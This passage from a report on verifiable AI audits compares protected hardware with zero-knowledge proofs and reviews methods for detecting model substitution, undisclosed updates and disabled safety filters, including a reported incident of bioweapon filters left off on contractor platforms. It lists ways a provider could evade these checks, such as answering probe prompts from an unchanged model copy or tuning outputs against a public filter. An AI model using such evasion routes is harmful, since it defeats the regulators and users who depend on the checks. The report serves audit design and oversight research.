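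One side starts the TEE and pays for it, which lets that side switch the machine off but gives it no other privilege. Both sides check the attestation. They can first exchange a mock model and mock prompts to make sure their programs work together. They then upload the real material and review each other's code, and the TEE runs the test only after both have approved it. They agree beforehand on who will receive the result.

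AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a protected H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The prompts came from a reserve set that MLCommons, an industry consortium, had never run on any model. They covered hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the replies. They could therefore notice unexpected problems, but the final judgment relied on people rather than on a program whose hash anyone could check. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

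The main finding was that the evaluations could be done. Trask and colleagues report no scores, and their figure of less than 5% for computing overhead comes from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than from the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware did. A law that required dozens of these audits each year would therefore need standard contracts and standard code to keep legal work from delaying the technical work.

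The pilot supports a weaker claim than Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", because Trask and colleagues disclose three gaps. Some of Google's code was proprietary and too difficult to rewrite, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. Outsiders could read the operating system's source code but could not rebuild it to get the same hash. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which may have been sensible for a first trial with a cooperative company. But Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and AVERI had to rely on Google for much of the evidence that Google was not reading the prompts.

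The pilot also had a narrower purpose than Attestable Audits. It protected each side's secrets during a test, but Trask and colleagues do not describe a public log or a signature that would let customers check which model was answering them. Combining the two designs would be more useful to a regulator than using either alone.

NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on further evaluations that use the same software, and intends the results to inform voluntary standards. Those standards could specify who may verify an attestation and exclude the provider from that role.

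### When the hardware fails

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) move trust from the provider to the chip maker, and researchers have broken the protections of several TEE products. Supporters reply that the parties can use more than one vendor, stop trusting faulty hardware, and guard the machine.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three products has an independent 10% chance of being broken. Forging all three results would require breaking all three products, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%, while stealing the weights would require breaking at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A provider with valuable weights might reasonably refuse. Independence is also hard to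 achieve for large models, since the GPU results described above all come from Nvidia chips. Two machines with different main processors could still have the same flaw in their GPUs.

Revocation means withdrawing trust from hardware or software that has a known fault. An attestation shows which version of the protective software a machine is running, so an auditor can refuse to send data to an outdated one. For GPUs, the checking software can also use an Nvidia service to find out whether the company has revoked a chip's certificate. If someone discovers a fault after an audit, the regulator can use the log to find the affected results and order new tests. But revocation cannot undo a leak. A provider can repeat an audit in an afternoon, but it can't take back stolen weights, and the auditor would have to write new prompts to replace leaked ones. A TEE's secrecy therefore needs a higher standard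 of proof than the accuracy of its results.

Physical security makes some attacks harder, because an attacker who needs to open the machine must first reach it. The provider and the auditor could place it in a data center that belongs to neither of them, with seals, cameras and a visitor log. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do with nuclear material. The protection needed depends on who might attack. A company that faces a fine for breaking the 3% rule has far fewer resources than a government that wants to hide a military project, and it has more to lose if an inspector finds a broken seal. For an ordinary domestic audit, a TEE in a guarded building that the provider doesn't control is probably enough.

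## Audits checked by zero-knowledge proof

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can run the test on its own machines without anyone having to trust the chips or guard the building. The software produces a proof, a file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. Generating a proof takes far more computing than using protected hardware, and in 2025 Reuel and colleagues considered proofs too slow for larger models. But in November 2026, Anthropic published a prototype that can prove what a model with 400 billion weights replied to a prompt.

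### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that they differ. Ben takes one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. He then shows them to Ana and asks whether he swapped them. If the colors differ, Ana always answers correctly. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Ben never learns which ball is red.

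*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) lists three properties for proofs in AI audits, and the game has all three. Completeness means an honest prover can always convince the checker. Soundness means a dishonest prover almost never can. Zero knowledge means the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. The game has this last property because Ben already knows whether he swapped the balls, so he could have written down Ana's correct answers himself.

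For the same reason, Ben's notes wouldn't convince anyone else, since he could have invented them. An audit needs a proof that strangers can check later. Many systems therefore replace Ben's choices with numbers calculated from a hash of the proof so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. Ana can't pick her own questions, because any change to the proof changes them. But she can try again in private, as often as her computer allows, until the questions suit her. A one-in-a-million chance of cheating successfully on each try is therefore much too high. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates an error of about 1 in 10³¹ for a recent system.

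*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) warns that people often call a proof "zero-knowledge" when it is only short. Such a proof can be sound and still reveal secrets.

### An audit as a formal statement

Luck and colleagues use the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. The auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate, and the company doesn't want to reveal it. Let h be the model, and let the test set contain n past claims, x₁ to xₙ, with the correct decisions y₁ to yₙ. The rule requires an accuracy of at least τ. The company publishes a commitment to h, and then proves that it knows a model that matches the commitment and satisfies

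(1/n) × Σ 1[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ] ≥ τ

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the model's decision is right and 0 when it is wrong. The commitment, the test set and τ are public, while the model and the random string inside the commitment stay secret.

With ten claims, where A means approve and D means deny, the calculation might look like this:

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
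| Correct decision | A | A | D | A | D | D | A | A | D | A |
| Model's decision | A | A | D | D | D | D | A | A | A | A |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model scores 8 out of 10, so it just passes if τ is 0.8. An outsider learns that it passed, but not that it got exactly eight right or which two it got wrong. If τ were 0.9, the company could not produce a valid proof. Even if the company had another model that scored ten out of ten, that model would not match the commitment.

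Each proof reveals a single yes-or-no fact, but an auditor can combine several to learn more. An auditor who saw the company succeed at 0.8 and fail at 0.9 would know that the score was exactly eight.

Under the 3% rule, the provider would have to prove that the model gives at most 29 toxic replies to 1,000 prompts. The proof would also have to cover the scoring program, which adds a lot of work if that program is itself a neural network. Alternatively, the provider could give the auditor the replies to score, with a proof that each came from the committed model.

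In both versions the provider sees the prompts, because its own computers run the test. The provider must therefore commit to its weights before it receives the prompts, and the auditor can't safely reuse the prompts on the provider's next model. A commitment to the prompts can still hide them from the public.

### Why neural networks are expensive to prove

Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that developers have to rewrite a model's whole computation as additions and multiplications in a finite field before a proof system can work on it. In a finite field, numbers start again from zero when they reach a large prime, much as a clock starts again after 12. The prover then has to show that each of these operations is correct.

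A cheat can exploit the wraparound. On a clock, 9 + 5 = 2, so a proof that checked only clock arithmetic would accept 2 as the sum. Sable's prime, about 2.1 billion, is small for this purpose because one step in a language model can produce totals of more than a billion. Solberg therefore had to add limits to every step so that no total could pass the prime unnoticed.

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and checking a product takes far less computation than calculating it. To test whether A × B = C, a checker can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the full product takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million. Many proof systems use a more elaborate version of this check.

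No such shortcut exists for non-linear steps, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. A finite field has no ready-made exponential function, so the developer prepares a table of allowed input-output pairs, and the prover shows that each pair it used appears in the table. Language models apply softmax to scores that relate each token to all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 16,384 tokens produces about 134 million scores in each of the many places where the model compares tokens.

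Solberg counts about 700 billion table lookups for a text of that length and a model with 32 billion weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time on models with just over a billion weights, even with a text of only 512 tokens.

### From small classifiers to 400 billion weights

Early systems worked on much smaller models. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, credit South and co-authors with showing that a company could prove a model's accuracy or bias statistics without revealing the model. Waiwitlikhit and co-authors extended the idea to training with a system called ZkAudit, which let a company prove facts about how it had trained a model and on what data. An auditor could then check for copyrighted material or signs of censorship without seeing the data. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, ZkAudit could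 handle a recommendation model and MobileNet v2, an image classifier small enough to run on a phone.

Language models were harder to handle. *NanoZK* (2026) compared its own method with EZKL, a widely used toolkit for proofs about AI models. On a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, EZKL could not handle layers wider than 512, while the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a width of 768. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), another tool produced a proof for the bigger GPT-2 Large, but it took almost nine minutes for 16 tokens on an ordinary processor.

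Specialized systems have done much better on GPUs. The table compares zkLLM, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Weights | 7 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion |
| Proving time | 388 seconds | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens |
| Checking time | 2.4 seconds | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
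| Proof size | 0.18 MB | About 140 MB | 19 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve proves many requests together, so its nine seconds is an average (1,024 tokens at 110 tokens per second).

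Llama 4 Maverick appears to be the largest language model for which anyone had proved the full computation by late 2026. Its size is a little misleading because it is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, about 17 billion in this case. Solberg estimates that FlashProve takes about as long per weight used and per token as Sable does on an ordinary model. Even so, progress has been fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

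At this speed, a periodic audit is practical. If each of the 1,000 prompts and its reply filled FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, the proofs would take about 2.6 hours on one H100 GPU. The auditor would receive about 19 gigabytes of proofs and need nearly five hours to check them on a 24-thread processor. The token limit is a bigger problem because a long conversation or document would exceed it, though Sable can handle 16,384 tokens.

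By default, a FlashProve proof also checks only one generated token, the one after the text in the window. An optional setting checks every token of a reply but accepts some tokens that the model did not rank first. This may leave a dishonest provider some room to steer a reply away from abuse. Sable checks every token, the random choices among likely words, and the rule for when the reply stops.

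But Sable does not hide the weights. Each proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would let someone reconstruct the weights. That doesn't matter for an open-weight model. A customer could use the proof to check that a hosting company is running the published version. A provider of a closed-weight model could not safely use Sable as it stands.

FlashProve's developers, who included researchers from EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and Anthropic, proved the protocol's three properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++ for everyday use, and the two agreed on every test. But the developers don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match. A fault in the verifier could let a false result through. The prover has not been formally verified, and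 a fault in it could leak the weights. The test on Llama 4 Maverick could not have revealed secret weights, because that model's weights are public.

Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype and has not announced plans to use it for Claude, its own commercial model.

### The integer version of a model

Commercial models normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round after almost every operation. The exact rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the machine handles at once, but proof systems need arithmetic that gives the same result every time. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove the computations of an integer version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original.

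Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B preferred the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points lower than the originals on a general knowledge test. These losses are small for a user, but one different token can change everything that follows it. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version of FlashProve's test model matched the integer version's first choice at every token.

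Like a compressed model, an integer version could therefore pass the 3% rule when the version on sale would fail. The proof would be correct, but for a model that nobody uses. The simplest solution is for the provider to sell the integer version. Solberg built software to run Sable's integer model and found it about as fast as a common compressed version when serving one user. With 32 users at once, the integer model generated text at 79% of the compressed version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process their prompts. A regulator could reasonably require the provider of a high-risk service to sell the integer version, but the provider would lose customers if its competitors didn't have to do the same.

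In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes keeping the floating-point model and allowing for rounding. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation, and the proof checks randomly chosen pieces of it, accepting any result within a small tolerance. If a share σ of the computation is wrong and the proof checks k pieces, the chance of catching an error is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. Twenty checks would almost certainly expose a provider that had faked half the work, but would have only an 18% chance of catching one that had faked 1%.

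Song's default settings require more checks than that, but by design they tolerate a provider that skips just under half of the computation. This assumes that realistic cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, would affect nearly all of the computation, and a regulator would have to agree with that assumption before accepting the proof. The method is also still slow, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds on a GPU. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only a sample of a model's layers. It has worked on Llama-2-70B, though only in a single run with an integer version of the model.

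### Two designs for financial supervision

Banks use AI models to decide who gets a loan, and supervisors already require evidence that those models work. The models are usually much smaller than a chatbot, so proofs about them take less computation. Two projects have designed proofs for this setting.

Scaramuzza and colleagues' ZKMLOps is a framework for organizing such audits. A software architect and a machine-learning engineer first specify the audit's purpose, the stage of the model's life it covers, and the model, data set or statistic to examine. They then choose a proof system, preferably one that produces short proofs, needs no secret setup and can resist quantum computers. The software stores the committed files, runs the chosen proof system and tracks each audit.

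The researchers built this software and connected it to two proof systems. They tested it on models for tabular data and on several sizes of MobileNet v2. The coordination added little time, and this overhead became negligible as the proofs grew. Their financial-risk audit is a use case for the design. Uddin and colleagues object that it shows the protocol is feasible but does not match proofs to a supervisor's specific requirements.

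ZK-SR117 is named after SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on managing the risks of banks' models. Uddin and colleagues tested it on real mortgage applications from 2022. The first statistic was the demographic-parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates. If a model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 640 of 1,000 from another, the gap is 0.06.

Uddin and colleagues split 32,768 applications into 32 chunks and proved each separately, in under four seconds per chunk, or about two minutes in all. A simpler design that added up all the rows at once failed beyond a few thousand rows because the totals grew too large. The combined result was within 0.0029 of the gap in the full held-out data. This is accurate enough for most purposes, but if the legal limit were 0.050 and the proof gave 0.049, the true gap could still be above it. They therefore treated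 the supervisor's decision as a statistical test and simulated how many rows the supervisor would need to keep wrong decisions rare.

The second statistic was calibration error, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the actual outcomes. This took about 15 seconds per chunk.

The team also found that a placeholder code in the data had been distorting both the proofs and the fairness statistic. They corrected it and published their cleaning rules. A proof can show that a bank calculated a statistic correctly even if some of the rows it used should not have been in the data.

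Much of ZK-SR117 is still a proposal. Uddin and colleagues list nine requirements, from stress testing to independent validation, but have built and tested proofs for only two. They tested one class of model, and their software could not handle gradient-boosted trees, which are common in lending. They also used a fixed, published number to choose the sample of applications, so a bank that knew the number in advance could predict which applications the audit would include. A real audit would need an unpredictable public source of random numbers instead, which they plan to use.

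### Choosing between proofs and protected hardware

The table compares the two methods as they stood in late 2026.

| | Protected hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 1% to 40% slower for most work | About 40 to 95 times the computing |
| Largest model tested | 397 billion weights | 400 billion weights, with text of up to 1,024 tokens |
| What it runs | The ordinary model | Usually an integer version |
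| Whom to trust | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Does the provider see the prompts? | No | Yes |
| What can leak | The weights and prompts, if someone breaks the hardware | The model's architecture, and possibly more from the time a proof takes |

Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that protected hardware is faster and easier to use, but argue for proofs because proofs don't require trust in a chip maker. Proofs reduce the need for trust but don't eliminate it. Some proof systems, including the one behind ZK-SR117, depend on a setup ceremony in which several people generate secret numbers and destroy them. If all of them kept their numbers and worked together, they could forge proofs. FlashProve and Sable are based on hashes and need no ceremony. Someone still has to check the software, as with hardware, but any number of independent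 experts can check the published code, whereas few people can inspect a chip.

An attacker who breaks protected hardware may be able to steal the provider's weights. A flaw in a proof system could let a false result through and mislead the regulator, but it would not expose the weights, because they never leave the provider's own machines. A provider might therefore prefer proofs even though they cost more.

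Protected hardware is the better choice for checking the 3% rule. The auditor's prompts are secret and expensive to replace, and a proof would require the auditor to show them to the provider. Hardware can also run the model exactly as customers use it, with long conversations and random choices among words. Protected hardware is also better for most domestic audits of large chat models, as long as the machine is well guarded.

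Proofs are better when the provider or its government controls the machine and has the resources to attack it, as in an agreement between rival countries. They also suit audits of small models where the test data needn't stay secret from the provider, such as an audit of a bank's fairness statistics. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for audits on demand, where heavy computation per test is tolerable, and methods that need less computation for a continuous stream of requests.

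A regulator could also use proofs to spot-check a service that runs on protected hardware, if the provider sold the integer version. An official could send 500 prompts from ordinary accounts and ask for proofs of the replies afterward. If the provider had secretly used another model for a random 1% of replies, the official would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of catching at least one. At FlashProve's speed, an honest provider could produce all 500 proofs in under 90 minutes on one GPU.

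## Whether an audit result holds for the system in use

Protected hardware or a zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model gave 24 toxic replies to an auditor's 1,000 prompts. But a legislature would adopt the 3% rule to protect people who use the chatbot afterward, with their own prompts. Premise 5 of the argument for verifiable audits is that the tools prove what the rule is about. That is true only if the provider still runs the model that passed, still has the filters switched on, and would get a similar result on new prompts.

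### Matching certificates

An early discussion of the problem, *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), described customers asking whether predictions "are actually coming from the original audited model". It suggested a trusted registry of models, audits and findings that customers could consult. In the two-stage scheme that Reuel and colleagues described a year later, the certificate sent with each reply must match the one the registry stored after the audit.

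The comparison can detect changes only in the parts of the system that the certificate covers. A certificate for the weights alone would not reveal a change to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a provider places before every conversation. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. A hash of the weights would have matched throughout, because altering the prompt doesn't change the weights.

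The company that deploys a model isn't always the one that developed it, and Ansari warns that a deployer might lie about the model it is running or tamper with the attestation. Of the 20 mechanisms in *Beyond Training*, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari considers them ready only when the deployer cooperates. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A reseller that quietly substitutes a cheaper model is not cooperating but has fewer resources than a state, and a regulator would need some way to catch it.

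### Updates between audits

An audit certificate matches the system in use only if the system hasn't changed since the audit, and providers change their systems often. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 model services from 10 companies for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes that the companies had not disclosed, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a service would have about a 58% chance of changing at least once in the year after its audit (1 − e^−0.86).

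The rate varied widely between companies. Fireworks had nine suspected changes across 14 services, and OpenAI had none across 19. Some of the 37 suspected changes may have been harmless, because the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

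Requiring a new audit after every change would discourage useful repairs. A provider that discovers how users are making its chatbot produce abusive content should be able to block the method that same night. It would be better to let the provider register the new version immediately, say which part changed, and rerun the test within a few days. Running 1,000 prompts on protected hardware costs little. A newly trained model would still need a full audit before release.

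Small changes can also add up. Suppose a rule exempts any update that raises the rate of toxic replies by no more than 0.1 percentage points. A model that passed at 2.4% could reach 3.1% after seven exempt updates. The rule should therefore compare each version with the last one that passed a full audit, rather than with the version before it.

All of this depends on a reliable record of versions. Reuel and colleagues suggest a registry that follows models over time, but leave open what it should contain and how anyone would verify the entries. A hash of every component, with the date it went into service, would be a reasonable minimum. The hashes would reveal nothing about the weights, and an investigator could use the entries after a complaint to establish which version had been running.

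### Comparing outputs from outside

Most services don't attach certificates to their replies. Researchers have therefore looked for changes in what a service returns to ordinary customers.

Chauvin and colleagues' method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Their software sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the software averages each token's values over two sets of requests. It then takes the mean absolute difference:

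S = (1/m) × Σ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

Here m is the number of different tokens, and ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ are the two averages for token i. In the live study, the software compared neighboring 24-hour periods and flagged a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for an established test that compares whole replies. But the method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them. A provider could also recognize the one-letter prompt and answer it from an unchanged copy of the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need log probabilities,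 costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and has been run on 131 services.

These methods compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, so they would not detect that the provider had replaced the audited model before the first request. A regulator could avoid this by having the protected machine record the audited model's log probabilities during the audit, then using them as the baseline.

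Other tests compare a service with a trusted copy of the model the provider claims to run. Substitution is harder to detect when the provider uses another model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when 20% of the responses came from a substitute, one such test detected it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports better results. The method measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. For token t, let sₜ be the surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave to that token. Let Hₜ be the average surprisal the model would produce at that point, and σₜ² the variance. The score for the whole reply is

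z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Replies from the claimed model should score around zero, and few should score above 3. But honest providers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely words. These settings tend to shift all the scores together. The software adjusts its assumed temperature until the scores balance around zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the service if the count is higher than genuine copies of the model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 configurations.

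The researchers tried this on 26 services they had classed as honest, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They then built mixtures in which a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies. With 200 requests, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than 16 cents in fees. It did worst when the substitute was an older version of the claimed model, served by the model's own developer. Under ordinary user settings, the method never caught the older version when it wrote 10% of the replies, and caught it only 7% of the time when it wrote 25%. This is a serious weakness for audits, because regulators often need to tell one version of a model from the next.

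False alarms also accumulate over repeated tests. If 5% of tests give a false alarm, a regulator who tested an honest provider every week for a year would have about a 93% chance of flagging it at least once (1 − 0.95⁵²). A flag is therefore a good reason to demand records or a stricter test, but not to impose a fine.

A test that needs a trusted copy of the model is hard to apply to closed-weight models because outsiders don't have the weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) deals only with open-weight models. *AgentProv* (2026) uses the developer's official service as the reference for a closed model, which can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer. A protected machine could instead hold the weights that the provider committed to at the audit. An official could then collect replies through ordinary accounts and send them to the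 machine, which would score them and release only the result.

An official testing an AI service would need to spread the requests over time. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a service can switch between machines, number formats and routing rules, so a test's results apply only to the period when it ran. Two hundred requests sent on a Tuesday morning would not detect a provider's switch to a cheaper model during the evening rush.

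### Recomputing a sample of replies

A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can get firmer evidence by repeating part of the work. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the randomness in how a model picks its words by having the provider and the verifier share a seed, a starting value that determines the sequence of random numbers.

The provider generates its reply as usual. The verifier then runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and checks which token that copy would have chosen at each step with the same random numbers. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the others, the software measures how far the provider's token fell short of the verifier's choice, and averages the shortfall over many tokens. The software could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

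The provider does no extra computing. The verifier can process a finished reply several times faster than a model can write one, and it needs to check only a small sample. The method also detects faults in how the service chooses tokens. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The fault was in the software that chose the tokens, so checking a hash of the weights would not have revealed it.

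Small changes are harder to detect when the provider and the verifier use different chips. For one of the models, a temperature of 1.1 was hard to distinguish from 1.0 once the honest runs included two kinds of GPU. A second version of the method compares compressed records of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy. But a provider could evade this version by writing any text it liked, running the text through the right model afterward, and submitting the genuine internal values.

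For a closed-weight chatbot under the 3% rule, recomputation on a protected machine is probably the best compromise. The provider could serve most customers on ordinary hardware, while the regulator checked a few hundred randomly chosen replies each month. The provider would have to record the seeds and commit to its replies before learning which ones the regulator would check.

### Whether the safeguards are still on

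A product that runs the audited model can still break the rule if its filter is off. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 toxic replies to 1,000 prompts, and a filter blocks 27 of them. The auditor counts the remaining 23, and the product passes at 2.3%. If the provider later switches off the filter, the rate rises to 5% even though the model is unchanged.

Something similar happened at Anthropic, apparently by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company found that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate its models' replies. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the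 problem.

Anthropic later had one of its models search the exchanges. The model flagged 62 as high-risk, not counting those from Anthropic staff's own work or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist. It disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same one.

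An audit of Anthropic's public products could have found every filter working, because the failure was on a route the public didn't use. A rule about safeguards therefore has to list every route to the model, including those for staff, contractors and business partners. The company's own assurance would not have been enough either, even if everyone there was honest, because its February 2026 risk report had not covered the contractor platforms.

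Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a tool for proving that a filter ran. The tool runs a published filter inside a trusted execution environment, along with a program that passes every message through the filter. The developer then loads its own private agent, an AI program that can use tools to carry out tasks. For each reply, the hardware signs a hash of the filter program and a hash of the message and reply. A user can check the signature in about five milliseconds.

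The researchers tried altering the filter's code, the signed record and the reply, and the check failed every time, as it should. Replies took about a third longer on average. The machine cost only 19 cents an hour, though that was about 18 times as much as a basic one. The design also eases the problem of frequent updates, because the developer can change its agent without invalidating the proof that the filter ran.

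But a filter that runs can still miss things. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also practice against it until harmful replies get through. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety. A regulator could address the missed content by testing the published filter on fresh examples and setting a minimum catch rate, but this would not prevent developers from practicing against the filter.

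The demonstration also did not show which model gave the verdict, because the protected program sent its text to a copy of Llama Guard on an outside service. The signature showed only that the program had requested a verdict from that service. Running Llama Guard inside the protected machine would solve this problem but require a larger machine.

A signed reply also proves nothing about unsigned ones. A provider could attach valid proofs to its filtered replies while serving other people through an unfiltered route. Customers' software could reject replies without a proof, but people on the unfiltered route may want unfiltered replies and accept them without one. Detecting such a route requires comparing the number of signed replies with the provider's total output, or inspecting the provider's systems directly.

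### One test set and everything else

Even if the model and its filters never change, users will type prompts that the auditor didn't try. Luck and colleagues distinguish between passing on one audit set and having the audited property across the whole distribution, meaning all the cases the model could be given, weighted by how often they occur. They found that a model could achieve over 99% accuracy in an audit and under 30% on fresh data. Six of the nine published schemes for cryptographic audits they examined were at least partly exposed to this problem.

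Luck and colleagues ran their main experiments on small models, using tables of data about people, such as census and credit records, so the size of the gap may be different for chatbots. The published descriptions of three of the six schemes don't make clear whether the schemes are vulnerable, but the descriptions refer to public test data, and using it would make them vulnerable. The researchers don't claim that anyone broke the cryptography. The proofs were correct for the audit set, but a regulator would be wrong to assume that they also cover future customers.

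### Fixing the model before drawing the test

Luck and colleagues' remedy depends on the order of events:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws test cases at random from the distribution that the rule is about, and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves that the committed model meets the threshold on those cases.

The provider must commit to a model before the auditor draws the test cases, so it can't adapt the model to them. Because the cases are fresh, the results fairly represent how the model behaves on the rest of the distribution. Many earlier schemes also used commitments, but they either let the provider see the test before committing or didn't specify when the provider would see it.

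The pool of prompts the auditor draws from must also be new to the provider. If the auditor picked 1,000 prompts from a public list of 2,000, the provider could prepare for the entire list. Even prompts that protected hardware has kept hidden aren't completely safe to reuse, because a provider that fails, adjusts its model and tries again learns something from each result. The auditor should therefore limit the attempts or replace the prompts.

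Luck and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the procedure, but a friendly auditor could choose easy cases. To prevent this, the auditor could commit to a large secret pool of cases before the audit, and a public source of random numbers could then select from it.

An auditor can calculate how reliable a pass is. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, n the number of cases and δ a safety margin. The auditor accepts the model if its measured error rate is at most t + δ. The chance of failing a model whose true error rate is at most t, or of passing one whose true rate is above t + 2δ, is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, that chance is less than one in 1,000.

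Those values would be too loose for the 3% rule. With t at 3%, the auditor would accept a measured rate of up to 5% and could be confident only that the true rate was no higher than 7%. To guarantee 3% with a margin of half a point, the auditor would have to set t at 2% and use about 152,000 prompts. The number is so high because the formula covers every possible error rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. Toxic replies are rare, so a calculation suited to rare events would require far fewer prompts.

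### How many prompts the 3% rule needs

Suppose the provider fixes its model, the auditor draws 500 fresh prompts, and the model gives 12 toxic replies. The attested rate is 2.4%, and the certificate is correct. Another 500 prompts would probably give a different count, however. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fit the result. For an observed rate p and n prompts, its ends are

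[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

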